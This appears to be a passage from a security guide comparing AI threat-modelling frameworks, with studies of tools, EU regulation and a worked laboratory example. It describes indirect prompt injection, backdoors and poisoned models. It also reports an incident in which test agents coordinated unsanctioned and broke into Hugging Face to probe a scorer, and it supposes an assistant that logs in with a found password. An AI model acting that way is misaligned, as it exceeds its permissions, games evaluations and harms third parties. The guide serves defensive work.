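These entries don't record that the attack spread because the second agent trusted the first. ETSI's style of writing relations is better for this, since the analyst can add "the sending agent trusts the reading agent" and ask whether it should. The example also shows that dividing the work between agents has a limit, because the reading agent has no permission to send mail but can still influence one that has it.

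Some of the material missing from ATLAS may be in MITRE's other catalogue, ATT&CK. According to MITRE, the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds techniques that target or use AI. Anyone who reports a gap in ATLAS should therefore search both catalogues.

### What happens when people use the catalogues

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, tested whether a tool built on these sources could help people without security training. Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, combines the AI Exchange, ATLAS and a threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user draws a system with a set of 72 symbols for different kinds of asset. The tool looks up threats to those assets, and the user decides which to keep.

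For comparison, four experts first modelled a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom claimed any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a tutorial, read about the platform and used the tool to model it. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist.

Three of the seven participants did not identify every threat, so Von der Assen and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that participants "effectively identified all potential threats". The test was also easier than it sounds, because the tool's list of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of the 44.

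Von der Assen and colleagues don't say how many irrelevant threats people kept, only that users still have to discard some, so we can't tell whether the tool helped them to think. No second group worked from the same documents without the tool, so the experiment also can't show how much of the result was due to it. It does suggest that a layperson can produce a usable first draft, which an expert should then cut down.

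Their second test, at a legal advisory company, shows how a tool can leave out a threat that its sources contain. The company wanted an LLM to draft objection letters from customer records and case files supplied by an outside service. Its main stated goal was to keep customer data confidential. After filtering, three threats remained: a leak through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database.

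Prompt injection isn't among the three, although the case files come from outside the company. The filter probably excluded it, because OWASP classes indirect prompt injection as harm to the integrity of the model's behaviour. A user who asks only about confidentiality may therefore never see it, even though an injected instruction can cause the leak they are worried about.

The newest test of the tool dates from July 2026. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods to try on one company's system:

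- **AIaaS** (AI-as-a-Service) lists threats under STRIDE for an AI system's data, model, environment and processes.
- **ADMIn** looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is the tool described above.

The company's software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports using LLMs hosted by Microsoft. It resembles the mail assistant more closely than any other system in these studies. The researchers applied each method to the parts of the system that use an LLM, then compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

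| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

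The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, didn't apply. Of the other nine, AIaaS found three, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found four. None of the methods found excessive agency or supply chain, which are now third and fourth in OWASP's August 2026 ranking.

These are gaps in the methods and not necessarily in the frameworks. ThreatFinderAI draws on ATLAS and the AI Exchange, and both now cover attacks through suppliers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods had symbols for parts such as third-party libraries or container images. A tool that looks up threats by the symbols in a diagram can't find threats to parts that users can't draw.

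The study covers a single system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP category. When a match was unclear, they left the category empty, so some "No" entries may be close matches. Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had only read a report on the results and hadn't used any of the methods.

One of them said that prompt injection "was a real eye-opener", and that the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. For a team like this, a method that finds four out of nine categories is already an improvement. The mail company could use such a tool too, as long as someone then checks suppliers, permissions and output handling by hand.

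### How many of the threats are specific to AI?

Garcia, a security architect at JPMorgan Chase, argues by contrast that the catalogues overemphasise AI. In his slide deck *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, which gives his own opinions and not the bank's, he sorts the threats in six catalogues by their main route of attack. He calls a threat "data-centric" if that route is data.

| Type of threat | Catalogues | Data-centric | Specific to the type |
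|---|---|---|---|
| General | AI Exchange, OWASP's Machine Learning Top 10, PLOT4AI | 27 of 42 | not counted |
| Generative | OWASP's material on LLMs | 10 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Agentic | OWASP's agentic guide, the Cloud Security Alliance's Maestro | 20 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

Garcia concludes that about two thirds of general AI threats are extensions of old data security problems, and that companies should pay to protect data before buying special defences for models. He recommends recording where data comes from, tracking how it changes, detecting tampering and restricting access.

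The figures are less reliable than they look. Garcia describes the 42 general threats as distinct, but 42 is the sum of the three catalogues' totals (12, 10 and 20). All three cover general attacks on AI, so he probably counted threats such as poisoning more than once.

The share also depends heavily on his definition of data, which includes anything that exists as bits and whose content shapes the model's behaviour: training data, prompts, retrieved documents, inputs, outputs and even the model's weights. This definition makes prompt injection a data problem almost automatically. A narrower definition that left out prompts and weights would give a lower share.

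Garcia overstates his claim about generative AI. He says that each of the 16 threats has an analogue in older kinds of AI, which may well be right, but he then says that none of them is new and that all are familiar failures of data security. An attack such as membership inference can be old in machine learning and still be unfamiliar to someone who secures ordinary software.

A better reply than disputing the counts is that a familiar kind of problem may not have a familiar solution. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine notes that programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but argues that defenders of AI systems can offer only statistical assurance, and even that with a lot of uncertainty. A team that files prompt injection under "poor input checking" may assume that better checking will fix it.

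When modelling threats, then, asking whether an existing control would work is more useful than asking whether the threat is new. If a contractor could change labels in the junk filter's training data, the company can have a second person review the changes, as it might for payments. If an employee could copy the filter's weights from a server, ordinary access control would address the threat. Garcia is right about both cases.

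He is less right about a partner firm that copies the filter through its queries, because the partner has paid for access and the company can't simply take it away. He is also less right about an email with hidden instructions, because the assistant's job is to read strangers' email. Countering these threats requires limits on what the partner can learn and what the assistant can do.

Garcia's figures also show that data matters less for agents. Only 29% of the agentic threats are data-centric, compared with 64% of the general ones. This doesn't fit his conclusion that every kind of model has the same attack surface. His advice to protect data first is sensible for the junk filter, but permissions seem at least as urgent for an assistant that can send mail.

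### An intrusion with no human attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a hacking test, though no person had told them to. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

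The incident belongs in two different threat models. For Hugging Face, it was an outside intrusion. The company could describe the agents' steps with ATT&CK and ATLAS much as it would a criminal's, and most of the controls would be the same. The number and speed of the attackers might change the likelihood of success, as ETSI argues about AI attackers in general.

OpenAI's threat model is the harder one, because the source of the harm was the system under test. ATLAS fits it poorly. Its techniques can describe what the agents did, but all its tactics begin with what "the adversary" wants, so the developer has to decide whether its own product counts as an adversary. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, an older think-tank report, recommends ATLAS for one approach and lists that approach's exclusive focus on adversarial actors as a limitation.

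ETSI's ontology has a clearer place for such agents, because its 2025 edition lets an analyst record an AI system as a threat agent. But this doesn't help the analyst predict what the agents might do.

Google's SAIF has the most direct entry, Rogue Actions, because it covers accidents as well as attacks, but Google writes mainly about an agent that acts for a user. An analyst would have to add the possibility that hundreds of agents cooperate and that the victim is an organisation with no connection to the test.

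The AI Exchange's controls on privilege and oversight would apply, but its matrix is less suitable. OWASP treats the misuse of an agent's tools as the effect of another attack, usually prompt injection, and here there doesn't seem to have been one. A team that checked the matrix row by row for an initial attack could easily conclude that the threat didn't exist.

A small company can face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose staff ask the mail assistant to find out why a partner firm hasn't paid. The assistant finds a password in an old email and uses it to log in to the partner's accounts system. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it was trying to do what it was told. To cover this, the company's threat model needs an entry for harm that involves no adversary, and its list of assets needs to include other people's property.

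### Why full coverage does not mean a complete list

ThreatFinderAI's results show how much a coverage score depends on the list of threats it is measured against. In 2024 the tool's catalogue contained all 44 of the experts' threats (100%). In 2026 it found four of the nine applicable OWASP categories (44%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first describes the contents of a catalogue and the second the results of an analysis.

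A taxonomy can also score 100% because its categories are broad. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) divides threats into nine domains and 53 sub-threats, and reports that all 133 AI incidents it examined from 2025 fitted into them. Two of the domains are Misuse and Unreliable Outputs, which together could cover a great many incidents.

It would be more informative to fix the taxonomy first and then apply it to the next year's incidents. Two people could classify each incident separately to see whether they choose the same entry. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague to guide an analyst, however many incidents they cover.

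Incident records are incomplete. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the available sources for the telecoms company Orange. The AI Vulnerability Database, one of the better-known collections, listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but its fields for details such as the attacker's intent or the stage of development are optional, and contributors mostly leave them empty.

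Krawczyk and colleagues add that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after deployment. A framework that covers every recorded incident could still miss attacks that victims haven't noticed. For example, if a partner firm copied the junk filter through ordinary queries, the attack might never appear in any database.

Agreement between frameworks is weak evidence that they are complete, because their compilers read the same papers and each other's work. OWASP tries to align the AI Exchange with MITRE and others, and CoSAI maps Google's risks to ATLAS. If the researchers they all rely on have overlooked an attack, the frameworks can all omit it and still agree.

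People in the industry don't claim the lists are complete. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) finds that existing frameworks provide foundations but that "significant gaps remain". This is a judgement, not a measurement, and some of the coalition's members sell security products, which the paper says companies urgently need. The finding still agrees with what the studies of methods and incidents suggest.

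The same caution applies to a single threat model. The mail company's analysts could mark every entry in ATLAS as considered and still miss the old password in the archive, because no published list could contain that fact about their own system. Two teams that model the system separately can get some idea of what each has missed by comparing their results, but only if they haven't both started from the same list.

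## Which framework suits which purpose?

The choice depends mostly on what the exercise has to produce. A company that needs to decide on controls should usually start with the AI Exchange. A team that has to explain how an attack would proceed, or prove that someone has already carried it out, needs ATLAS. SAIF is good for dividing the work between a vendor and its customer, and ETSI's ontology is good for agreeing on terms. The "GAIA Top 10" is not an option because there is no such document.

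### What to consider

Choosing a framework requires a more specific question than "Which threats does the system face?" The mail company needs a framework that covers controls if it is asking what has to change before its assistant may send replies without approval, and one that covers attack routes if it is asking how a stranger could get hold of client invoices.

The kind of system matters too. In its guide to the baseline requirements, ETSI (2025) suggests sources for threat modelling at the design stage of four example systems:

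| Example system | Suggested source of threats |
|---|---|
| Chatbot application | OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications |
| Fraud-detection model | AI Exchange |
| LLM platform | ATT&CK and ATLAS together |
| Open LLM from a small team | ATLAS or the AI Exchange, with a lightweight method |

These suggestions are optional, and they date from May 2025, before MITRE added its large batch of agent techniques, so they are a weak guide for anyone modelling threats to an agent. The advice still seems right for ordinary classifiers such as fraud detectors, because a list written for language models would leave out many of the threats they face.

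An organisation's role determines how much of a framework it needs. ETSI's European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, defines a Developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model and a System Operator as anyone who deploys one. A company that fine-tunes a rented model and then uses it is therefore both. A company that only rents a model can skip most threats to training.

ATLAS is the best source for colleagues who doubt that an attack is realistic, because MITRE links techniques to documented cases. Those who accept the threat and want to know what to do will find a set of controls faster in the AI Exchange.

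A threat model that others will cite needs stable sources. ETSI's editions are fixed and ATLAS has dated releases, while the AI Exchange and Google's site can change at any time. Licences also differ. OWASP has waived its copyright in the Exchange, but ETSI requires written permission to reproduce or modify TS 104 050, the current edition of its ontology. A team can cite TS 104 050 and describe threats in its own words, but it should ask before printing ETSI's diagram and check MITRE's and Google's terms before copying long descriptions.

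Staff time is easy to underestimate. At five minutes per item, a team would need more than eight hours for the 101 techniques in ATLAS, compared with an hour and a quarter for Google's fifteen risks. MITRE's platform filter reduces the time needed for ATLAS. ETSI's ontology is only 28 pages long, but ETSI lists two other documents as necessary for applying it, its older TVRA method and an international standard on AI terms. It also describes two more of its reports as essential for understanding the scope, which brings the total to five documents.

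*Security Threat Modeling for AI Based System Architecture* reviews frameworks from MITRE, NIST, Microsoft and others, and finds them hard to apply without considerable knowledge of machine-learning security. The laypeople in the experiment by von der Assen and colleagues produced a usable draft, but they had a tool that looked things up for them.

### What a second framework adds, and what it costs

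Combining frameworks is common. RAND, an American research institute, lists ATLAS, the OWASP guide (under its old name) and separate OWASP material on agents among the sources for its guide to AI security.

A second framework is most useful where the first is weak. A team that starts with the AI Exchange can add the steps of an agent attack from ATLAS, and one that starts with ATLAS can add accidents from SAIF. In either case the team needs only a handful of entries from the second framework.

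Using two frameworks in full creates duplicates. The brochure with hidden instructions, for example, would fill ten lines of the threat model.

Conflicting terms are a more serious problem because they can lead to the wrong control. In EN 304 223, ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, but OWASP also uses the term for documents that a model retrieves. If the mail company records the brochure as "data poisoning", a colleague who knows only ETSI's definition may review the junk filter's labels, which would do nothing about the brochure. "Model inversion" is also ambiguous, because ETSI uses it more broadly than NIST does, to mean inferring any sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.

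*Security Threat Modeling for AI Based System Architecture* attributes such inconsistency to each framework being a separate initiative. A sensible arrangement is to take the list and vocabulary from one framework and put references to a second in a separate column. A third is probably not worth a small team's time.

Some frameworks depend on a second source more than others:

- **ETSI's ontology** should never be the only source, because it has no list of techniques or controls to choose from.
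- **ATLAS** is not enough if the threat model has to cover accidents or duties under privacy law.
- **SAIF** is not enough if a reviewer will ask for evidence of attacks. A team with an agent also needs Google's separate material on agents.
- **The AI Exchange** comes closest to being sufficient by itself, at least for a classifier or a rented model without tools. For an agent, its entries on tools, memory and output are too broad.

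### What ETSI EN 304 223 requires

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

The standard's third principle sets out the duties on threat modelling. A provision that uses "should" rather than "shall" is only a recommendation, so an organisation can claim to comply with the standard without following that provision.

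| Provision | Who | What | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and System Operators | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and System Operators | Review the threat modelling regularly, and address attacks specific to AI | Should |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Not named | Carry out threat modelling and risk management for the risks that a new or changed setting creates, at any stage | Shall |
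| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Manage the risk from functions that a model has but the system doesn't need | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | System Operators | Apply controls to the risks found, taking account of cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk | Shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then System Operators | Pass on threats that the Developer cannot resolve, first to operators and then to users | Shall |
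| 5.1.3-3 | System Operators | Get assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks they are responsible for | Should |
| 5.1.3-4 | Developers and System Operators | Keep monitoring and reviewing the infrastructure | Should |

The first two rows come from the same provision, which requires an organisation to analyse threats but only recommends that its threat modelling cover AI-specific attacks. ETSI's three examples of such attacks (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) all concern training data. A company that considered only these would miss prompt injection, although ETSI mentions the indirect kind in the standard's introduction.

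The rule on settings requires the mail company to consider the resulting risks again whenever it changes which messages need approval, even if the change seems small.

An organisation can meet ETSI's standard using any of the four frameworks or none, because the standard has no normative references (documents that must be followed in order to comply). Under its third principle, the standard lists OWASP's AI Exchange, MITRE's list of mitigations and Google's quick guide to SAIF, among others, but only as useful reading. ETSI's own threat ontology is not in the list of references.

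### What the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty applies to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the sensitive uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices.

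Under the fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15*, a page with the official text, a high-risk system has to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The security measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they have to include measures against:

- poisoning of the training data;
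- poisoning of pre-trained components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The article doesn't mention threat modelling or name a framework. But a provider can hardly choose measures that suit the risks without first identifying them, and a threat model is an obvious way to do that. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency on a draft of the Act, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) similarly write that choosing appropriate measures depends on analysing the specific system, and that the risk assessment of a high-risk system should include the cybersecurity risks of its intended use.

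The article's list of attacks is a minimum for some systems and doesn't describe any particular one, so copying it into a threat model would be a mistake. For example, the list doesn't name prompt injection. The general duty would seem to cover it, though, because an email containing injected instructions is arguably an attempt to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults that can occur without an attacker, as well as feedback loops, in which a system keeps learning from the effects of its own biased outputs. A provider that relied on ATLAS alone would therefore have covered only the part of the article that deals with attackers. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and they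 identify shortcomings in how the Act sets out these duties.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the duties to begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

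The European Union cites late technical standards as one reason for the amendment. The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, doesn't appear to fill this gap, since its Estonian catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations. A catalogue entry doesn't settle a standard's legal status, but a company should not assume that meeting the ETSI standard also satisfies Article 15.

### A short decision procedure

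1. **Look for an outside obligation.** If a contract or a regulator names a framework, use it, and add another if it fits the system badly. If the obligation only describes a result, as EN 304 223 and the AI Act do, the choice is free.
2. **Write the question in one sentence and choose a framework to answer it.** For controls, choose the AI Exchange. For the steps of an attack or evidence that attacks happen, choose ATLAS. To divide duties with a vendor, or to keep attacks and accidents in one list, choose SAIF. For shared definitions, choose ETSI's TS 104 050. If more than one applies, put controls first, since a list of attacks protects nothing until someone acts on it.
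3. **Compare the choice with the system and the organisation's role.** If an important part of the system has no entry or only a broad one, add a second framework for that part. An agent's tools are a common example. TS 104 050 always needs a second source.
4. **Check that the team can use it.** There has to be an edition to cite, permission to copy whatever the team plans to publish, and enough time. If there is no time for the second framework, the threat model should state what it leaves out.

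### Four organisations

| Organisation | Main need | First choice | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group publishing its threat model | References that readers can look up | ATLAS | ETSI TS 104 050 |
| Hospital buying a diagnostic model | Controls of its own, and questions for the vendor | AI Exchange | SAIF |
| Company running an agent with customer data | Limits on what the agent can do | AI Exchange | ATLAS |
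| Standards or audit team | Terms that mean the same to everyone | ETSI TS 104 050 | ATLAS |

Suppose a university group has trained a model that spots crop disease in photographs, and will publish the weights with a paper. Readers in other countries should be able to look up each threat years later. ATLAS suits this because it has numbered entries, dated releases and public sources for its cases. If the group studies an attack too new for ATLAS, it can cite the original paper.

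The group can adopt ETSI's habit of writing out who threatens which asset through which weakness. This exposes assumptions that a list of ATLAS numbers would hide. For example, once the weights are public, every attacker has white-box access, so the group can no longer argue that evasion is difficult because attackers lack knowledge of the model.

ETSI says EN 304 223 is not designed for academics whose systems are only for research and won't be deployed. The group shouldn't rely on this exclusion if it expects farmers to use the model. ETSI's definition of a Developer includes individuals and covers open-source models, although some provisions apply less to them.

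Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for tumours in lung scans. Because the hospital doesn't train the model, it can use the AI Exchange's questions to quickly rule out most threats to development and focus on those involving its vendor, its patients' scans and its own servers. The Exchange also covers privacy, which matters more to a hospital than to most organisations.

SAIF divides controls between a model's creator and its consumer, which gives the hospital a ready-made outline for questions to the vendor. Some of its risks also include accidents, such as an unintended change to an input. If a new scanner produces slightly different images and the model starts to miss tumours, patients are harmed just as they would be by an attack. The hospital should use SAIF's list of risks but not Google's questionnaire, which is mostly about generative AI. Neither framework replaces a clinical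 safety assessment.

If the hospital asks for compliance with EN 304 223, the vendor has to tell it about any threats the vendor cannot resolve, and the hospital has to pass this information on to its radiologists. The hospital also has to test the system before using it. If it later fine-tunes the model on its own scans, it becomes a Developer too and should go through the questions again.

Any hospital can write the security measures it wants into the purchase contract, which is important because of the AI Act's dates. A diagnostic model that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device comes under Article 15 only from August 2028. If the vendor puts it on the market in 2027 and never changes the design significantly, the article may not apply to it at all, unless the system is intended for public authorities. A public hospital may need legal advice on whether it counts as one.

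**The company with an agent.** The mail company's assistant is an agent because it can search clients' letters and send replies. The company has forty employees and probably no security team, so the best starting point is a framework with a procedure and controls. The AI Exchange has both, and it also covers the junk filter. ATLAS then adds detail on threats the Exchange treats too broadly, such as poisoned memory, malicious tools and data leaks through image links.

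A larger company whose security team already uses ATT&CK should reverse the order, first identifying which techniques matter and then taking controls from the Exchange.

Two requirements in ETSI EN 304 223 fit this case well, whether or not the company has committed to the standard. The first limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. The second requires technical measures to support human oversight wherever that oversight serves as a control. An approval button that the agent's own configuration can disable would be hard to defend under the second requirement.

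Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the mail assistant, because summarising and answering business mail isn't among the high-risk uses above. That could change if the company used the assistant to sort job applications.

A standards or audit team that writes requirements for several industries needs fixed definitions more than a long list of attacks, so TS 104 050 is the natural first choice. The team still needs ATLAS to test whether the definitions work on real attacks. Prompt injection is a good test because TS 104 050's ontology has no class for it.

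An auditor starts with whatever the client has promised to meet. If that is EN 304 223, ETSI gives guidance on assessing conformity in TS 104 216. The auditor can't mark a client down for ignoring the ontology or ATLAS, because the standard requires neither, but both are useful for asking questions. If a client's threat model says only "prompt injection: mitigated", the auditor can use the ontology to ask who the attacker is, which asset is at risk and what protects it. The auditor can then pick ten ATLAS techniques that fit the system and ask what the client decided about each. A client with good answers passes that test even if its threat model never mentions ATLAS.

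## How is a threat-modelling exercise run so that others can check it?

A threat-modelling exercise is scientific if the team records its scope, sources and judgements well enough for another team to repeat it. If the second team reaches a different answer, it can find the judgement on which the two differ.

In an invented example, a cell-biology laboratory has an AI assistant made up of a rented LLM and an image classifier. The LLM finds and reads papers on the web, and can submit jobs to the university's computing cluster through the laboratory's account. The classifier, which the laboratory fine-tuned from a downloaded model, sorts microscope images into healthy and damaged cells. A security engineer models the threats with a biologist who uses the assistant every day.

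### The question, the scope and the diagram

The analysts first write down one question: how could an outsider, or a mistake by the assistant, make the cluster run unwanted jobs or put false results into the laboratory's papers? They also list what they leave out. The university's IT department maintains the cluster's operating system, so the analysts assume that the cluster enforces each account's limits.

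Analysts record their assumptions because later judgements depend on them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf. It lists three untested assumptions, such as that attackers cannot forge digital signatures, separately from eight security requirements whose failure it examines. A reader who doubts an assumption can then see what the analysis would miss if that assumption were false.

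A team can easily make the mistake of including only the model in the scope. The mistake is visible in the finished list, where every threat ends in a wrong label or a bad answer and none mentions the job account. *Security Threat Modeling for AI Based System Architecture* sorts the weaknesses of machine-learning systems into algorithmic, supply-chain and deployment weaknesses. A team that looks only at the model will find the algorithmic ones, such as evasion, but will probably miss a compromised software library or training server.

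Next, the analysts draw the components and number the data flows, so that each threat can refer to them.

| Flow | From | To | What crosses | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper websites | LLM | Text and figures | Anyone who can post a paper |
| 2 | Researchers | LLM | Requests | Laboratory staff |
| 3 | LLM | Classifier | Images to sort | Staff, and outsiders if the LLM passes on a figure |
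| 4 | Labelled images | Classifier | Training examples | The two students who label them |
| 5 | Model-sharing site | Classifier | The downloaded model | Whoever published it |
| 6 | LLM | Cluster | Job scripts | Anyone who can steer the LLM |

Flows 1, 5 and 6 cross trust boundaries because they connect the laboratory to the public web or to the university's machines. Arrows like flow 3 are easy to get wrong. The laboratory meant the classifier for its own microscope images, but nothing stops the LLM from sending it a figure from a paper. The analysts noticed this only when they compared their drawing with a week of the assistant's logs. Any connection that appears in the logs but has no arrow in the drawing is an error.

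Both analysts work from the same diagram, so that they judge the same system. The experiment in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) likewise gives all participants a finished diagram, because earlier research had found that drawing one is difficult. But both analysts will overlook whatever the diagram omits. Le (2026) writes in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* that later steps usually expose missing parts, so having to return to the diagram is normal.

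### Versions, free lists and catalogues

The analysts choose ATLAS so that outsiders can look up their sources, and they add Google's SAIF list to cover accidents. They save the July 2026 ATLAS data file and a dated copy of Google's page. They also record the versions of the LLM, the classifier and the assistant's settings, because a vendor can change a rented model overnight.

Aviv and colleagues had good reason to specify which version of the system they studied. Earlier researchers had found that attackers could reuse old payment authorisations in version 0.1 of AP2, and version 0.2 added defences in April 2026. A threat model for "AP2" with no version number would be wrong about one of the two versions. One attack that Aviv and colleagues demonstrate tricks an agent into using version 0.1, which lacks the new defences.

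Reviewers can spot the use of an outdated catalogue when entry names no longer match their numbers, or when a threat model of an agent cites no entries on agents.

Before they open either catalogue, the analysts each spend two hours listing every threat they can think of. They don't talk to each other, and they don't ask a chatbot for ideas, since two people who ask the same chatbot will get similar lists. The biologist lists 24 threats and the engineer 20. Sixteen are on both lists, which leaves 28 different threats.

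The free lists come first because a catalogue directs people's attention to the threats it contains. When a team uses a catalogue as a checklist, the threats they write down all match catalogue entries, repeat the catalogue's wording and name no part of the system. A free list usually contains at least a few threats that match no entry, because they depend on local facts.

The analysts then go through ATLAS and SAIF and add twelve candidates they had missed, which makes forty. One way to do this is to take each catalogue entry in turn and ask whether every step of the attack is possible in the system. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, 2025) recommends starting from the system instead. The analyst first records what an adversary could do to each asset, in graded terms: read all of it, read part of it, infer something about it, add to it, and so on.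 The analyst then looks for attacks that need only those abilities.

In the laboratory, for example, an outsider can add text to the LLM's input but cannot read the training images. This list of what an outsider can and cannot do stays valid when MITRE publishes a new technique, so the analyst can compare the technique's requirements with the list instead of studying the whole system again.

The downloaded model is harder to assess because the laboratory never saw how its publisher trained it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise writing down an assumption about such a component and the reason for it, such as the publisher's reputation or the amount of outside research on the model. A reviewer can then dispute the reason, even a weak one like "widely used, and several groups have tested it".

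### One format for every threat

A list of short phrases is of little use to a reviewer. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study in the car industry, one team used STRIDE and documented 27 threats, but the researchers could not judge 15 of them because the descriptions contained too little information. A second team used a variant of STRIDE that concentrates on fewer threats and documented 13, all of which the researchers could confirm. The first team had worked fast and described some threats in more detail than others. A fixed format would have kept the level of detail consistent.

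Aviv and colleagues describe each threat by its actor, attack surface, required capability and goal. Later in the paper they add a fifth element, the type of deployment. This is useful because some attacks work in only one type of deployment, but a team should settle its format before it writes the first record.

The laboratory's format has eleven fields. The analysts fill in the first seven when they record a threat and the other four in later steps. Six of the forty records follow. Records numbered up to 28 come from the free lists, and those with higher numbers come from the catalogues.

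| | Record 1 | Record 7 | Record 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A paper makes the assistant run an attacker's job | A backdoored classifier mislabels a doctored figure | The assistant uses made-up measurements from a paper |
| Found by | Both analysts | The engineer | The biologist |
| Who | Anyone who can post a paper | The publisher of the downloaded model | A dishonest author |
| What they need | The assistant has to open the paper | The laboratory has to use the model, and an image with the trigger has to reach it | The paper has to look relevant |
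| Route and weakness | Flows 1 and 6: the LLM may obey hidden text, and nobody approves jobs | Flows 5, 1 and 3: the LLM can send figures to the classifier | Flows 1 and 6: nobody checks values that the LLM copies into a job |
| Harm | Stolen computing time, deleted results | False labels in a survey of published images | A false result in the laboratory's own paper |
| Entry | ATLAS AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS AML.T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model; AML.T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger | No exact match; the nearest is ATLAS AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning |
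| Engineer / biologist | Accept / accept | Accept / reject | Reject / accept |
| Decision | Accepted | Accepted: the logs show that figures reach the classifier | Accepted: the question covers false results |
| Control | The cluster runs only approved job templates | The classifier takes images only from the microscope | A researcher confirms each copied value |
| Priority | High | Low | High |

| | Record 22 | Record 33 | Record 36 |
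|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The assistant submits the same job hundreds of times | Loading the downloaded model runs hidden code | An outsider finds out whether an image was in the training set |
| Found by | Both analysts | ATLAS | ATLAS |
| Who | Nobody: the assistant makes a mistake | The publisher of the downloaded model | A curious outsider |
| What they need | A job that seems to have failed | The laboratory has to load the file | Query access, scores and a candidate image |
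| Route and weakness | Flow 6: the account has no daily limit | Flow 5: the file format can contain code | None: outsiders never see the classifier's scores |
| Harm | The month's computing time is gone overnight | The attacker gets the job account's password | None: the images show a standard cell line, not patients |
| Entry | SAIF, Rogue Actions; none in ATLAS | ATLAS AML.T0018.002, Embed Malware; SAIF, Model Source Tampering | ATLAS AML.T0024.000, membership inference |
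| Engineer / biologist | Accept / accept | Accept / accept | Reject / reject |
| Decision | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected; reopen if the laboratory trains on patients' images or puts the classifier online |
| Control | A daily limit on the account | The laboratory loads only formats that cannot contain code | None |
| Priority | Medium | High | None |

### Two separate judgements

Each analyst decides alone whether a threat applies and writes down the reason before any discussion. The threat in record 7 was a backdoor, which is useless unless an input with the trigger reaches the finished model. The biologist rejected the threat because outsiders cannot put images under the laboratory's microscope. The engineer accepted it because of the figures in papers. Their written reasons showed that they agreed about the attack but disagreed about flow 3, which they could settle by looking at the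 logs.

The table shows all forty pairs of judgements.

| | Biologist accepts | Biologist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer accepts** | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| **Engineer rejects** | 4 | 12 | 16 |
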